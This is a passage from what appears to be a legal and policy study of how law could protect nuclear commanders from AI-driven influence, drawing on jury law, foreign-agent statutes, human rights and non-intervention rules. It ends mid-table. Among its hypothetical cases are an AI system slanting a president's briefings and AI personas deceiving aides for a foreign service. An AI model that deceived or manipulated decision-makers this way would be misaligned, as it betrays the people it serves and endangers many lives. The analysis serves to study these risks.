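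Requiring AI systems to disclose that they are machines would help an aide who mistook an AI persona for a real academic, but not a leader who already knows that a chatbot is a machine. Disclosure also would not reveal who had instructed the system or what it had left out, and a foreign service running a covert operation would have no reason to comply.

### Protection for jurors, judges and people who trust an adviser

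American federal law makes it a crime, punishable by up to six months in prison, to try to influence a juror by writing to them about a matter before them. The message does not have to be false, threatening or manipulative, and the attempt does not have to succeed. A separate, more serious offence covers corruption and threats.

Courts have kept the rule on written messages to jurors narrow, partly to protect free speech. In 2012 a federal judge dismissed charges against Julian Heicklen, a retired professor who had handed out leaflets about jurors' rights outside a Manhattan courthouse. The judge held that the law covers only writings about a specific case or issue before a juror. The same distinction could separate a newspaper article on nuclear strategy from a private message urging a president to respond to an attack shown on warning screens.

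In *Remmer v. United States* (1954), the Supreme Court presumed that private communication with a juror about a pending case was harmful, and required the government to show otherwise. Later courts have disagreed about how strong this presumption is. A similar presumption could help when an investigator can show that improper influence reached a commander but not what effect it had.

In England and Wales, jurors themselves commit an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if they deliberately research their case during the trial. The offence covers asking a question as well as searching the internet, so a juror who asked a chatbot about the defendant would probably commit it, even if the answer was accurate.

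Judges have more freedom because they need help with their work. The American Bar Association's model code, which most states have adopted in some form, generally forbids a judge to consider private communications about a pending case or to investigate the facts independently. But judges may consult their staff and other judges if they make reasonable efforts to avoid facts outside the record and still decide for themselves. They may also obtain written advice from a neutral legal expert if they notify the parties and let them respond. A judge who accidentally receives an improper message must tell the parties what it contained.

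The contract doctrine of undue influence protects people in a relationship of trust or dependence. In American law, a person can usually cancel a contract if they agreed to it because of unfair persuasion by someone who dominated them, or whom they were entitled to trust to act in their interest. The doctrine seems to fit an AI adviser that a leader has come to rely on. Abusing the leader's trust could be enough, even if the adviser never lied.

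The signs that courts look for do not transfer well to nuclear command, though. In *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District*, a 1966 California case, a teacher resigned after two school officials visited him at home. He had just been arrested and had not slept for about 40 hours. The court's warning signs of excessive persuasion included an unusual time or place, a demand to finish at once, heavy emphasis on the dangers of delay, several persuaders against one person, and no time to consult independent advisers. A genuine launch-on-warning conference could show every one of these signs, so a court could not use the list to distinguish manipulation from the official procedure.

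The remedy would not help either, because a court can cancel a contract and restore much of what each side had before, but it cannot recall a launched missile. The doctrine could still inform a duty that applies before a decision is made, such as requiring suppliers of briefing software to disclose any stake they have in what a leader decides.

### Foreign agents, covert action and the armed forces

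Other laws protect government more directly. Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938, people who work within the United States to influence its policies on behalf of a foreign government, political party or company must register with the Justice Department and disclose their activities. Accredited diplomats and several other groups are exempt. The Act permits the influence itself, on the theory that officials and the public can judge a message better if they know who is behind it.

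The Act is poorly suited to AI personas because it applies to people and organisations that act as agents within the United States, and a foreign intelligence service could run its personas from abroad without employing any such agent. American prosecutors faced a related difficulty with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian company whose staff posed as Americans online. In 2018 they charged the company with conspiring to defraud the United States, partly by obstructing the Justice Department's enforcement of the Act.

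Britain's National Security Act 2023 goes beyond registration. Under the Act, a person can commit an offence by making a misrepresentation for a foreign power, intending to affect how someone carries out their public functions. The misrepresentation can be about the person's identity or purpose, and presenting true information in a misleading way can also count. The offence combines the two approaches by specifying both a forbidden technique and a protected function. Of the laws compared here, it comes closest to covering a foreign attempt to deceive a nuclear commander, but it does not cover mistakes, domestic software suppliers or a leader's own use of a chatbot.

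American law also forbids the government from taking any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media" (50 U.S.C. § 3093(f)). The word "policies" could include nuclear policy. But the statute defines covert action as secret government activity to influence conditions abroad, so the ban mainly prevents agencies from using foreign operations to influence Americans. It would not obviously apply to a military office that slanted its briefings to the president, and it does not bind foreign governments or private companies.

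The same statute that protects US politics from covert influence lets a president authorise covert action to influence political or military conditions in other countries. Any agreement to protect foreign nuclear commanders from such influence would require the United States, and other states with similar practices, to give up some of their freedom to use it.

Section 2387 of title 18 separately protects the armed forces. It makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to urge or cause disloyalty, mutiny or refusal of duty among service members with intent to undermine their loyalty, morale or discipline. An AI-generated message that told launch crews to disobey a valid order could qualify. A message that tricked a warning crew into reporting a false attack probably would not, because the crew would believe they were doing their duty. The section also does not protect the president,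 who is a civilian.

Such a law can also discourage truthful advice. Service members must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and telling them so is different from urging mutiny. Yet in November 2025 the Pentagon cited section 2387 when it announced a review of Senator Mark Kelly, a retired naval officer who had appeared in a video reminding troops that they could refuse illegal orders. A broad ban on influencing nuclear personnel could similarly keep a lawyer, or an AI legal assistant, from warning a crew that an order appeared unlawful.

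### The test cases under both approaches

The table applies both approaches to five of the six hypothetical cases. The middle column shows how the test in Article 5(1)(a) would work without the military exclusion. The last column extends the rules for jurors and judges to nuclear commanders by analogy. None of these results describes current law for nuclear command.

| Case | AI Act's ban on manipulation, without the military exclusion | Rules for jurors and judges, by analogy |
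|---|---|---|
| A: military software ranks strike options | Applies only if the ranking misleads, for instance through a hidden criterion | Allow it, as they allow help from a judge's staff, if the commander still decides |
| B: a warning summary omits a dissenting sensor by mistake | Probably does not apply to an honest error, but might if the supplier took too little care | Rules on outside contact do not apply, because the summary is official |
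| C: foreign AI personas cultivate a leader's aides | Applies if significant harm is reasonably likely | Forbid private messages about a pending decision, even if they are true |
| D: a leader consults a commercial chatbot | Applies only if the chatbot manipulates or deceives | Forbid the leader to gather facts this way |
| F: an AI system slants its briefings | Probably applies, unless the slant was incidental and the developers took precautions | Unclear, because the rules assume a person who communicates improperly |

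With the exclusion restored, the AI Act would not apply to cases A, B and F, and in case D it would bind only the company. Its ban would still be somewhat useful as a model for case F. The Commission accepts that a system can deploy manipulative techniques that no human intended, so a rule with similar wording would avoid the difficulty of proving intent on the part of the software or its makers.

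The role-based rules work best in case C. Under the AI Act, an investigator would have to show that a persona's deception was likely to distort a decision and cause significant harm. This would be hard if the persona spent two years sending an aide accurate articles and friendly messages. A rule modelled on jury protection would apply as soon as the persona raised a pending nuclear decision, but not during the two years of cultivation, when no decision was pending. To cover that period, the law would have to make the false identity itself an offence.

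In case D, the AI Act regulates the company and leaves the leader free to ask the chatbot anything, while jury law restrains the person who asks. Regulating the company is easier to enforce, but only the leader can avoid relying on a chatbot that is honest but wrong.

### Whether a commander resembles a juror

The comparison with jurors has some appeal because verdicts and nuclear decisions both give a few people power over the lives of others, and outsiders have strong reasons to interfere. Jury law also avoids the philosophical disputes over manipulation. A court only has to establish that someone sent a juror a letter to influence the case, not whether the letter exploited a weakness or offered good reasons.

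But a juror can do the job in isolation because the court brings them the evidence, often over days or weeks. If outside influence reaches a juror anyway, the judge can replace them or order a new trial. A president in a nuclear crisis has to act on information that changes by the minute, and some of the most valuable information may arrive through private channels. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the president's brother Robert Kennedy privately met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. Kennedy told him that American missiles would leave Turkey, which helped to end the crisis. A strict ban on private contact between foreign representatives and a president's advisers would have forbidden that conversation.

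Besides isolating jurors, courts protect them by improving the evidence they hear. Witnesses testify under oath, and each side can question the other's witnesses. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate a defendant's rights if they withhold important evidence in the defendant's favour, even in good faith. The *Brady* rule resembles case B much more closely than the rules on outside contact do. It offers a legal model for a duty to display conflicting readings, which would give the president more information instead of less.

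Judges and senior officials are a closer comparison than jurors because their work requires advice. Under American administrative law, when an agency decides a case or makes a rule through formal hearings, an official must put on the public record any private communication from an interested outsider about the merits. A classified version of this rule could let a president take a call from anyone, while staff recorded who had called and whether AI had produced any of the material. During a seven-minute decision, the staff would probably have time only to flag the material as unverified.

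Even the comparison with courts is imperfect. Disclosure protects a court case because an opposing party can answer the improper message. A nuclear decision has no opposing party with a right to reply, and the advisers closest to that role speak only if the president wants to hear them. Nor can anyone in the chain of command discipline a president during a crisis, as a judge can discipline a juror who breaks the rules. The duties would therefore have to fall mainly on the staff, the suppliers and the outsiders who try to reach them.

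## Freedom of thought, freedom of expression and the right to life

A rule that restricted outsiders' contact with nuclear commanders would limit what people can say to those in power, so it would have to comply with human rights law. But human rights law might also require some restriction, to protect either the commander's freedom of thought or the lives of the people a nuclear strike would kill. The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966. Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states have joined it, while China has signed but not ratified it. The UN Human Rights Committee, made up of 18 independent experts, monitors compliance with the Covenant and publishes its interpretations as "general comments". These do not bind states, but courts often give them weight.

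### Absolute protection for thought and opinion

The Covenant allows exceptions to many rights. A state may restrict speech, for example, if national security requires it. But the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 22* (1993) holds that Article 18 permits no limits on freedom of thought, even in a public emergency, and that the freedom covers thoughts on all subjects, not only religion. The Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) takes the same view of Article 19(1), the right to hold opinions without interference. It also treats any effort to coerce someone into holding or abandoning an opinion as a violation.

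The right to freedom of thought is absolute, so if manipulating a president counted as interference with it, no purpose could justify the manipulation, not even preventing a nuclear war. Software that exploited a president's fears to make them wait during a false alarm would violate the right, as would software that pushed them towards a launch. Because people influence one another's thoughts all the time, an absolute right can work only if "interference" has a fairly narrow meaning.

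In *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, then an independent expert reporting to the UN, tries to work out where permissible influence on thought ends. He describes how scholars distinguish coercion, which uses force or threats, from modification, which changes the brain directly, for instance with drugs. Manipulation works through a person's psychological processes but takes control of them. Persuasion is normally permissible, since the Covenant's drafters did not want "coercion" to include "moral or intellectual persuasion".

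Shaheed suggests identifying manipulation by asking whether the person gave free and informed consent, whether a reasonable person would notice the influence, whether the influencer exploits an imbalance of power, and whether there is harm. Some of the scholars Shaheed consulted think harm is not required, and that an influence that undermines rational decision-making can violate freedom of thought even if it leads to a good result.

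Among the earlier hypothetical cases, the AI personas and the slanted briefings fit these factors best. The aides have not agreed to correspond with a foreign intelligence service, and they cannot easily discover that they are doing so. The president has agreed to a briefing but not to its slant. The imbalance of power is greater in the briefing, because an aide can stop answering messages, while a president with seven minutes to decide may have no other account of the attack. A rival's open threats and a leader's own use of a chatbot fit the factors poorly.

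No court has settled any of this. Shaheed was collecting scholars' views and found only one case in which the Committee might have considered freedom of thought. In *Kang v. Republic of Korea* (2003), the South Korean authorities had pressed a prisoner to renounce communism, which is very different from giving someone a misleading warning summary.

### Mental self-determination and neurotechnology

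Some scholars want a more explicit right. In *Crimes Against Minds* (2014), the legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel argued that the law protects bodies and brains much more thoroughly than minds. They proposed a human right to mental self-determination and a new criminal offence of severely interfering with another person's mind. Shaheed cites their paper for the view that conscious, uncoerced influence such as persuasion is usually, but not always, legitimate.

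A new right would give courts a clearer basis for hearing manipulation cases, but they would still have to decide what counts as manipulation. Experts whom Shaheed consulted warned against hasty laws that ban every alteration of thought, because these could hinder legitimate persuasion and medical treatment.

Governments have made more progress on devices that act on the brain. In November 2025 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. UN News (2025) describes it as non-binding guidance that treats freedom of thought as keeping control over one's mind and body. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) defines neurotechnologies as devices and systems that measure, analyse or influence the nervous system, and includes coercion and military use among the risks. The recommendation would be relevant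 to a headset that monitored or stimulated a launch officer's brain, but applying it to a chatbot would be a stretch, because a chatbot affects the nervous system only in the way a book does.

### Whether a commander could claim a violation

People keep their freedom of thought when they take public office. The UN Human Rights Committee accepts that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights can protect public figures, although even heads of state must tolerate criticism. A government that drugged its defence minister to change their mind about a war would violate the minister's rights.

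A misleading briefing is a harder case, because a president who decides whether an attack is real is exercising a public power rather than a personal freedom. Armed forces also constantly shape their members' professional judgement through training, doctrine and orders, and an absolute right that covered this judgement would call much of that into question. But official and private thoughts are not fully separate. A foreign intelligence service that spent two years exploiting an aide's loneliness would affect the aide's private life as well as their work, so the aide would have a stronger claim than a warning officer who relied on a faulty display.

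Even if commanders hold the right, a foreign state may not owe it to them. Article 2(1) of the Covenant obliges a state to respect the rights of people "within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction", which the United States has long interpreted as excluding people abroad. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the right to life more broadly, holding that a state has duties towards people outside its territory if its military or other activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. This reasoning could extend to freedom of thought, since an intelligence service that runs AI personas intends to change what its targets think. But states would be unlikely to accept that extension, because espionage has always relied on deceiving people and much of it would then violate human rights.

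The commander's own state has a clearer duty, because the Committee requires states to protect people's freedom of opinion from private parties, as far as the right can apply between private parties. A government could cite this duty when regulating a company whose chatbot manipulated officials.

Consent complicates the claim further. A president can agree to let software rank strike options, but cannot give informed consent to a slant in the rankings that they do not know about. A warning officer who would lose their post by refusing to use the software does not consent freely. But a president who enjoyed a chatbot's flattery might knowingly accept the risk of being swayed by it, and a rule based only on the president's rights would then offer little reason to intervene. The people who would die in a mistaken strike have not accepted that risk, and the president cannot waive their rights.

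### The right to life of the people at risk

Article 6 of the Covenant requires states to protect life by law and forbids them to take it arbitrarily. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* (2018), states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from companies and other states, unless the measures would burden them disproportionately. A state can violate the right even if nobody dies. The foreseeability test suits nuclear risk better than the EU AI Act's requirement that harm be "reasonably likely", because a mistaken launch can be foreseeable even if it is very unlikely.

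The UN Human Rights Committee also considers the threat or use of nuclear weapons incompatible with respect for the right to life and calls on states to destroy their stockpiles. It separately requires "adequate measures of protection against accidental use". This certainly covers a missile that launches because of a technical fault, but it is less clear whether it covers a president who deliberately orders a strike because of a false warning. The order would be intentional, but the president would not have given it without the mistake, and the danger to civilians would be the same. Excluding such an order would leave out the danger that the Cold War's false alarms showed most clearly.

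On the broader reading, a state's preventive duties would include testing its warning software for omissions, keeping independent sources of evidence, and investigating close calls. The Committee also expects states to consider the right to life when they develop or acquire weapons and methods of warfare, which arguably include software that recommends targets. A state must also ensure that companies on its territory do not foreseeably endanger lives abroad. The United States might therefore owe people in South Asia some care over how an American chatbot would answer an Indian or Pakistani minister during a crisis. Testing the chatbot on crisis questions would be a modest burden, but monitoring every conversation would be a heavier one.

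A restriction based on the right to life avoids several difficulties with freedom of thought. It covers honest mistakes as well as manipulation, and it makes the commander's consent irrelevant. But the two rights can conflict when manipulation saves lives, for example by keeping a president from retaliating after a false alarm. A government could also argue that its ability to retaliate protects its own citizens by deterring attacks, so the right to life might not favour restraint in every design choice.

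Nuclear-armed states dispute much of the Committee's position. The Arms Control Association's *Human Rights Body Condemns WMD* reports that, while the Committee was considering the comment, several argued that weapons of mass destruction were outside the Covenant's scope. The International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the right to life continues to apply in war, but that the law of armed conflict determines which killings are arbitrary. It could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. The Committee had earlier rejected a complaint by thousands of people in the Netherlands about the planned deployment of nuclear missiles there, because their right to life was neither being violated nor under imminent threat.

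The duty to prevent accidental use of nuclear weapons is easier to defend than the claim that every use is unlawful, because a government can believe that nuclear deterrence is legal and still accept a duty not to launch by mistake.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a newer treaty, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, for signature in September 2024. The treaty could have spelled out what this duty requires of AI, but CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) explains that it excludes matters of national defence. That exclusion would cover software in the official NC3 chain. Parties also do not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must respect international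 law and democratic institutions.

The convention, as printed in the Dutch treaty series (Tractatenblad, 2025), requires parties to address the risks of AI systems that private actors develop or use. A party can do so by applying the convention's principles to companies or by taking other suitable measures. A government could therefore regulate a commercial chatbot that a leader consulted privately, but it would not have to set any specific rule about nuclear crises.

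The convention had not entered into force by late October 2026. It needs five ratifications, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. At that time, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories, including Britain, Israel and the United States, but only the European Union had ratified it.

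Its exclusion of defence does not remove a state's other obligations. The Covenant has no such exclusion, and the right to life still applies during armed conflict. The UN General Assembly affirmed in 2024 that international law applies throughout the life cycle of military AI, as UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* records.

### What a broad ban would silence

Article 19(2) of the Covenant protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, across borders and in any medium. Arguing with a leader about nuclear weapons is political speech, which the UN Human Rights Committee values particularly highly. In July 1945, for example, Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb signed a petition urging President Truman not to use it against Japan unless surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them.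 A law that made it a crime to use AI to influence nuclear decisions would criminalize scientists who drafted a similar petition with a chatbot today.

The same law would apply to a journalist who used AI to analyse satellite images of a missile base, or to protesters who used it to translate a leaflet. It could also hamper allies. In December 1950 the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington after Truman said the use of atomic bombs in Korea was under consideration. Governments do not have human rights, so Article 19 would not protect Attlee's official messages, but a state would have practical reasons to let its allies argue with it.

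Article 19(3) sets several conditions for restricting expression, and the table applies them to two illustrative bans. The broad ban forbids anyone from using AI to influence a nuclear command decision. The narrow ban forbids anyone from using AI to knowingly deceive a protected decision-maker, through a false identity or fabricated evidence, in order to influence such a decision.

| Condition | Broad ban | Narrow ban |
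|---|---|---|
| Legality: people can tell what the law forbids, and officials have limited discretion | Fails, because "influence" could include almost any comment on nuclear policy | Passes if the law defines its terms and the people it protects |
| Legitimate aim | Passes: national security and the right to life | Passes for the same reasons |
| Necessity: a direct and immediate connection between the expression and a specific threat | Fails for most speech, such as a newspaper article | Strong for forged warning data, weaker for a persona that only befriends an aide |
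| Proportionality: the least intrusive means that would work | Fails, because labelling or a ban on deception would restrict less speech | Probably passes if penalties are moderate and satire is exempt |

A state would find it as hard to justify restricting the slow cultivation of aides under the necessity test as under the AI Act's harm requirement, because the necessity test requires it to show the precise nature of the threat. Its case would be stronger if it could show that the persona sought access to a nuclear adviser on a foreign government's instructions.

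The requirement of knowledge also matters because the Committee advises states to avoid penalising false statements about public figures that people publish by mistake and without malice. A journalist who reported a missile launch in good faith, relying on a faulty AI analysis, should not be guilty. The Committee also considers general bans on particular websites or information systems incompatible with the Covenant, so a state could not easily justify blocking a chatbot for the whole population merely because a minister might consult it. Restricting its use on official devices would affect far less speech.

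A ban could harm the freedom of thought it was meant to protect. Shaheed cites a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights who argues that an ill-informed person cannot think freely. If so, cutting a president off from outside views could do more damage than letting some misleading ones through.

### American free-speech law

The First Amendment to the US Constitution would lead to similar results. Courts apply "strict scrutiny" to most laws that restrict speech because of its subject, which means the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Preventing a mistaken nuclear launch is a compelling interest, but the broad ban would fail the tailoring requirement because it would punish a large amount of honest speech.

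The narrow ban is more likely to survive a court challenge, although American law protects some lies. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won a military medal. The justices in the leading opinion distinguished it from laws against lying to federal officials on official matters or impersonating them. A forged warning message to STRATCOM would be much closer to those offences than to a boast about a medal. A ban on all anonymous messages would be more vulnerable, since the Court held in 1995 that people have a right to hand out anonymous political leaflets.

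The US Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so a foreign intelligence service could not invoke them to protect its personas. But Americans have a right to receive foreign ideas. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that made the post office hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it. A ban on AI-written foreign messages could violate that right even if the sender had no First Amendment rights.

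Rules inside the official chain raise far fewer problems. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Court held that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for statements they make as part of their official duties. The Pentagon could therefore require officers to label AI-generated assessments or leave untested models out of briefings. The law is less settled on how far the First Amendment protects a commercial chatbot's answers. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

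### Propaganda for war

Article 20(1) of the Covenant requires states to prohibit propaganda for war. Human rights treaties rarely require such restrictions on speech. The UN Human Rights Committee interprets the ban as covering propaganda that threatens or results in an act of aggression or a breach of the peace contrary to the UN Charter. The Committee adds that a state that fails to prohibit such propaganda may also fail in its duty to protect life.

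An AI-generated campaign urging a government to launch an unprovoked nuclear strike could count as banned propaganda. But the ban does not cover advocacy of self-defence, and a message exploiting a false alarm would probably present retaliation as self-defence. The ban also does not apply to manipulation that keeps a leader from responding to a real attack. "Propaganda" usually refers to messages for a wide audience, so the term would not easily cover a private briefing.

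*Propaganda for War & International Human Rights Standards* (Aswad, 2023) describes how the European Union acted on the ban after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, suspending Russian state-sponsored broadcasters for spreading propaganda for war. The EU's General Court upheld the suspension as consistent with the Covenant and with European human rights law. But the measures also required social media companies to remove users' posts that contained the banned broadcasts, and search engines to hide the outlets' content. A restriction aimed at a foreign government can therefore affect ordinary people who share its material, including those who want to criticise it.

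Many states have limited their obligations under Article 20(1), the ban on war propaganda. The United States accepted Article 20 only as far as its own protection of free speech allows. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), that protection covers even advocacy of violence unless the speaker aims to cause imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. Britain reserved the right not to pass further legislation, and France declared that "war" means a war that violates international law. The Nordic countries and the Netherlands also made reservations. Of the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only Russia has accepted the ban without a reservation or declaration about it. A proposal to outlaw AI-written arguments for nuclear use would face the same objections from the United States and Britain. A ban on forged evidence and false identities would still leave people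 free to argue for war.

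## Influence between states: non-intervention, deterrence and arms control

Foreign governments have the strongest motives to deceive a rival's nuclear commanders, and national courts can seldom punish them for it. In peacetime, the main legal limit on such operations is the rule of non-intervention, which forbids one state from coercing another on matters the other is free to decide. The rule is part of customary international law, so it binds all nine nuclear-armed states without a treaty. But it binds only states, so the acts of a company or a group of hackers breach it only if a state is responsible for them.

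### The test of coercion

In the 1980s the United States armed, trained and funded the contras, rebels who were fighting the government of Nicaragua. The International Court of Justice found in 1986 that this support broke the rule against intervention. Under the court's test, interference is prohibited if it concerns a matter that each state may decide freely, such as its political system or foreign policy, and uses coercion. The court wrote that coercion "defines, and indeed forms the very essence of, prohibited intervention", but did not define the word. The judges addressed only what they needed to settle the dispute, and arming rebels was coercive under any definition.

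The first part of the test is hard to apply to nuclear decisions. According to the same judgment, no rule limits a state's armaments unless that state has accepted one, so possessing nuclear weapons can be a free choice, but no state is free to use them to start a war of aggression. A foreign operation that persuaded a leader not to launch an unlawful first strike would arguably not interfere with a protected choice, while one that stopped a leader from lawfully defending their country would. Because the Court could not decide in 1996 whether nuclear use in extreme self-defence is lawful, the two governments could disagree about whether the choice was protected.

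### Whether deception can be coercive

Lawyers understand coercion in two main ways. On the narrower view, coercion resembles extortion. One state makes a demand and threatens harm if the other refuses. On the wider view, a state also coerces another by taking away the victim's control over a decision, even if the victim never notices. Secretly altering the vote count in a foreign election would be coercion only on the wider view.

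The Lieber Institute's *Rethinking Coercion in Cyberspace* applies the narrower view to foreign operations that used bots to sway American public opinion. It concludes that these did not meet the traditional standard because nobody issued an ultimatum or put direct pressure on the US government. It regards this as a weakness in the standard. *Covert Deception, Strategic Fraud, and the Rule of Prohibited Intervention*, a Hoover Institution essay by the lawyer Gary Corn, argues that the rule exists to protect a state's free exercise of its will. On this reading, strategic covert deception should be wrongful even without a threat.

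Governments have not settled what counts as coercion. According to the Cyber Policy Portal's summary, Denmark holds that neither treaties nor customary law define it. The German government accepts that online disinformation may be akin to coercion if it deliberately incites riots or civil strife that seriously disrupt an election, because the effects could be comparable to those of supporting insurgents. New Zealand went further in 2020 by listing a prolonged disinformation campaign against a country's pandemic response as a possible violation.

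Corn's reading fits the purpose of the rule better, since a leader who believes a forged attack warning is no freer than one who faces a real ultimatum. Both feel pressure to act at once, even though nobody has made a demand in the first case. But if every important deception between governments counted as coercive, ordinary bluffing in negotiations might become illegal, and few states would accept that. The German approach avoids this problem because it is based on scale and effects, so it suits a forged warning, which could have enormous effects, better than a slow campaign of persuasion.

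Two of the earlier hypothetical cases involve foreign governments. In case C, an intelligence service uses AI personas to cultivate a leader's aides. On the narrower view, this is not coercion, because the aides receive no threat and do not know a foreign state is involved. On the wider view, whether it is coercion depends on what the personas do. Befriending an aide or sending accurate articles leaves the government in control of its choices, but giving the aide fabricated evidence of an attack might not.

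In case E, a rival openly sends AI-written messages to deter a launch. These messages threaten serious harm unless the leader complies, so they are coercive even on the narrower view. They are still lawful if they only threaten lawful self-defence against an attack, because the leader has no right to attack. A nuclear threat meant to make a neighbour leave an alliance would be unlawful, since choosing allies is part of foreign policy. The use of AI does not change either result. The open threat is clearly coercive in law, but it is uncertain whether the secret deception is, even though the deception does more to prevent a leader from understanding the situation.

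### Ruses and perfidy in wartime

The law permits more deception once an armed conflict begins. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, allows ruses of war, including camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading them to trust that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that trust. One example is pretending to surrender in order to shoot the soldiers who come to accept. India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States have not joined the protocol, but an older customary rule against treacherous killing binds them too.

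Armies have used invented people as a lawful ruse. In the Second World War, the double agent Juan Pujol convinced German intelligence that he ran a network of 27 agents, all of them fictitious. Their reports helped persuade German commanders in 1944 that the Normandy landings were a diversion. An intelligence service could now use AI to create a similar network at much lower cost, with personas that answer questions at any hour.

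In wartime, case C would usually be a lawful ruse. It would become perfidy if, for example, a persona posed as a Red Cross delegate and lured a commander to a meeting where soldiers killed the commander. A forged missile warning would probably not be perfidy, because it does not invite anyone to rely on legal protection. The perfidy rule also protects the deceived enemy, whereas a forged warning might provoke a strike on a third country. The open threats in case E are also generally lawful in wartime, unless their main purpose is to spread terror among civilians.

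This permissive law would apply in one of the most dangerous situations. Dumbacher reports that most analysts worry about a conventional war that escalates. In such a war, both sides would already be free to mislead each other's commanders, so a rule that applied only in peacetime would give little protection.

### The deterrence objection

A government could object that influencing an adversary's nuclear decisions is exactly what its own nuclear weapons are for. Deterrence means persuading another leader that an attack would cost more than it gained. If a successful attack would bring a gain *G*, retaliation would impose a cost *C*, and the leader puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, then attacking looks worthwhile only if:

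*G* > *pC*

Suppose a leader values the gain from an attack at 10 units and the harm from retaliation at 1,000. The leader is deterred as long as they think the chance of retaliation is above 1 per cent. The other side therefore makes speeches, tests missiles and puts bombers on alert to make retaliation seem more likely or more harmful. All of this is influence on a nuclear command decision. A general ban on such influence would forbid the messages that deter the leader, and a state that obeyed it might invite the attack it wanted to prevent. This would be true whether people or AI systems wrote the messages, and governments will increasingly use AI to help write them.

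A ban limited to deception would not fully answer the objection, because deterrence also involves secrecy and bluff. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet intercontinental missiles when the Soviet Union had only a handful ready to fire. Leaders also threaten retaliation they might not carry out. A rule requiring honesty about such intentions could weaken deterrence, and nobody could enforce it.

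One reply is that states can give up false warnings and impersonation without giving up open threats. A threat deters only if the target knows who is making it, so impersonation does not help. A forged warning of attack undermines deterrence because it leads the target to believe that war has already begun, which removes its main reason for restraint. A state that wants to deter its rival therefore has an interest in the rival's warning system working properly.

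The reply works less well for other kinds of deception. The table gives a rough assessment of six.

| Deception | Does it help to deter an attack? | Cost of giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| Forging a warning that an attack is under way | No, it gives the target a reason to launch | Small |
| Impersonating a leader on a crisis channel | No, a threat needs a known sender | Small in peacetime, larger in war |
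| Hiding a real attack from the target's sensors | No, it helps a surprise attack | Large for a state that plans to strike enemy weapons first |
| Sending enemy crews a false order to stand down | Hardly, it limits damage after deterrence fails | Large |
| Using decoy warheads against missile defences | Yes, they help retaliation get through | Large |
| Exaggerating one's strength or resolve | Yes | Large |

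Nuclear-armed states might accept the restriction described in the first two rows, but the third is more difficult. The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, reports that experts worry about nuclear powers preparing pre-emptive attacks on each other's forces and command systems to limit the damage from retaliation. A state with such plans would want to keep the option of blinding its enemy, and its rival would want a ban for the same reason. The two would therefore disagree about the deception that most threatens the ability to retaliate.

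The categories also overlap more in practice than in the table. Decoy warheads produce false signals in warning radars, and a bluff can involve real bombers taking off. A rule would have to distinguish fabricated evidence about whether an attack is happening from misleading signals about what a state intends or can do.

### Why a state may want less human control

A government in a confrontation might gain from handing control of its nuclear weapons to a machine, although restrictions on AI in nuclear command are usually based on the assumption that governments fear losing control. The economist Thomas Schelling compared nuclear brinkmanship to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Similarly, a leader might make a suicidal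 threat believable by handing the launch decision to a computer.

The Soviet Union built something close to this during the Cold War, called Dead Hand or Perimeter. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who made the final decision. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz describe Dead Hand as basically defensive, because it was meant to guarantee retaliation. They fear that states could use a fully automated system for aggression instead.

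In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested the idea in three experiments in Britain. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin had threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia. In one version Putin kept control of the decision, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russia's early-warning systems detected NATO's missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

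In the first two experiments, each member of the public read one version. The second experiment left out a sentence stressing whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, so its two versions were more alike. In the third, members of parliament (MPs) read both versions in random order. The table shows how responses to the automated threat differed from responses to the human-controlled one.

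| Participants | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Support for defying the threat | Perceived risk of accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|
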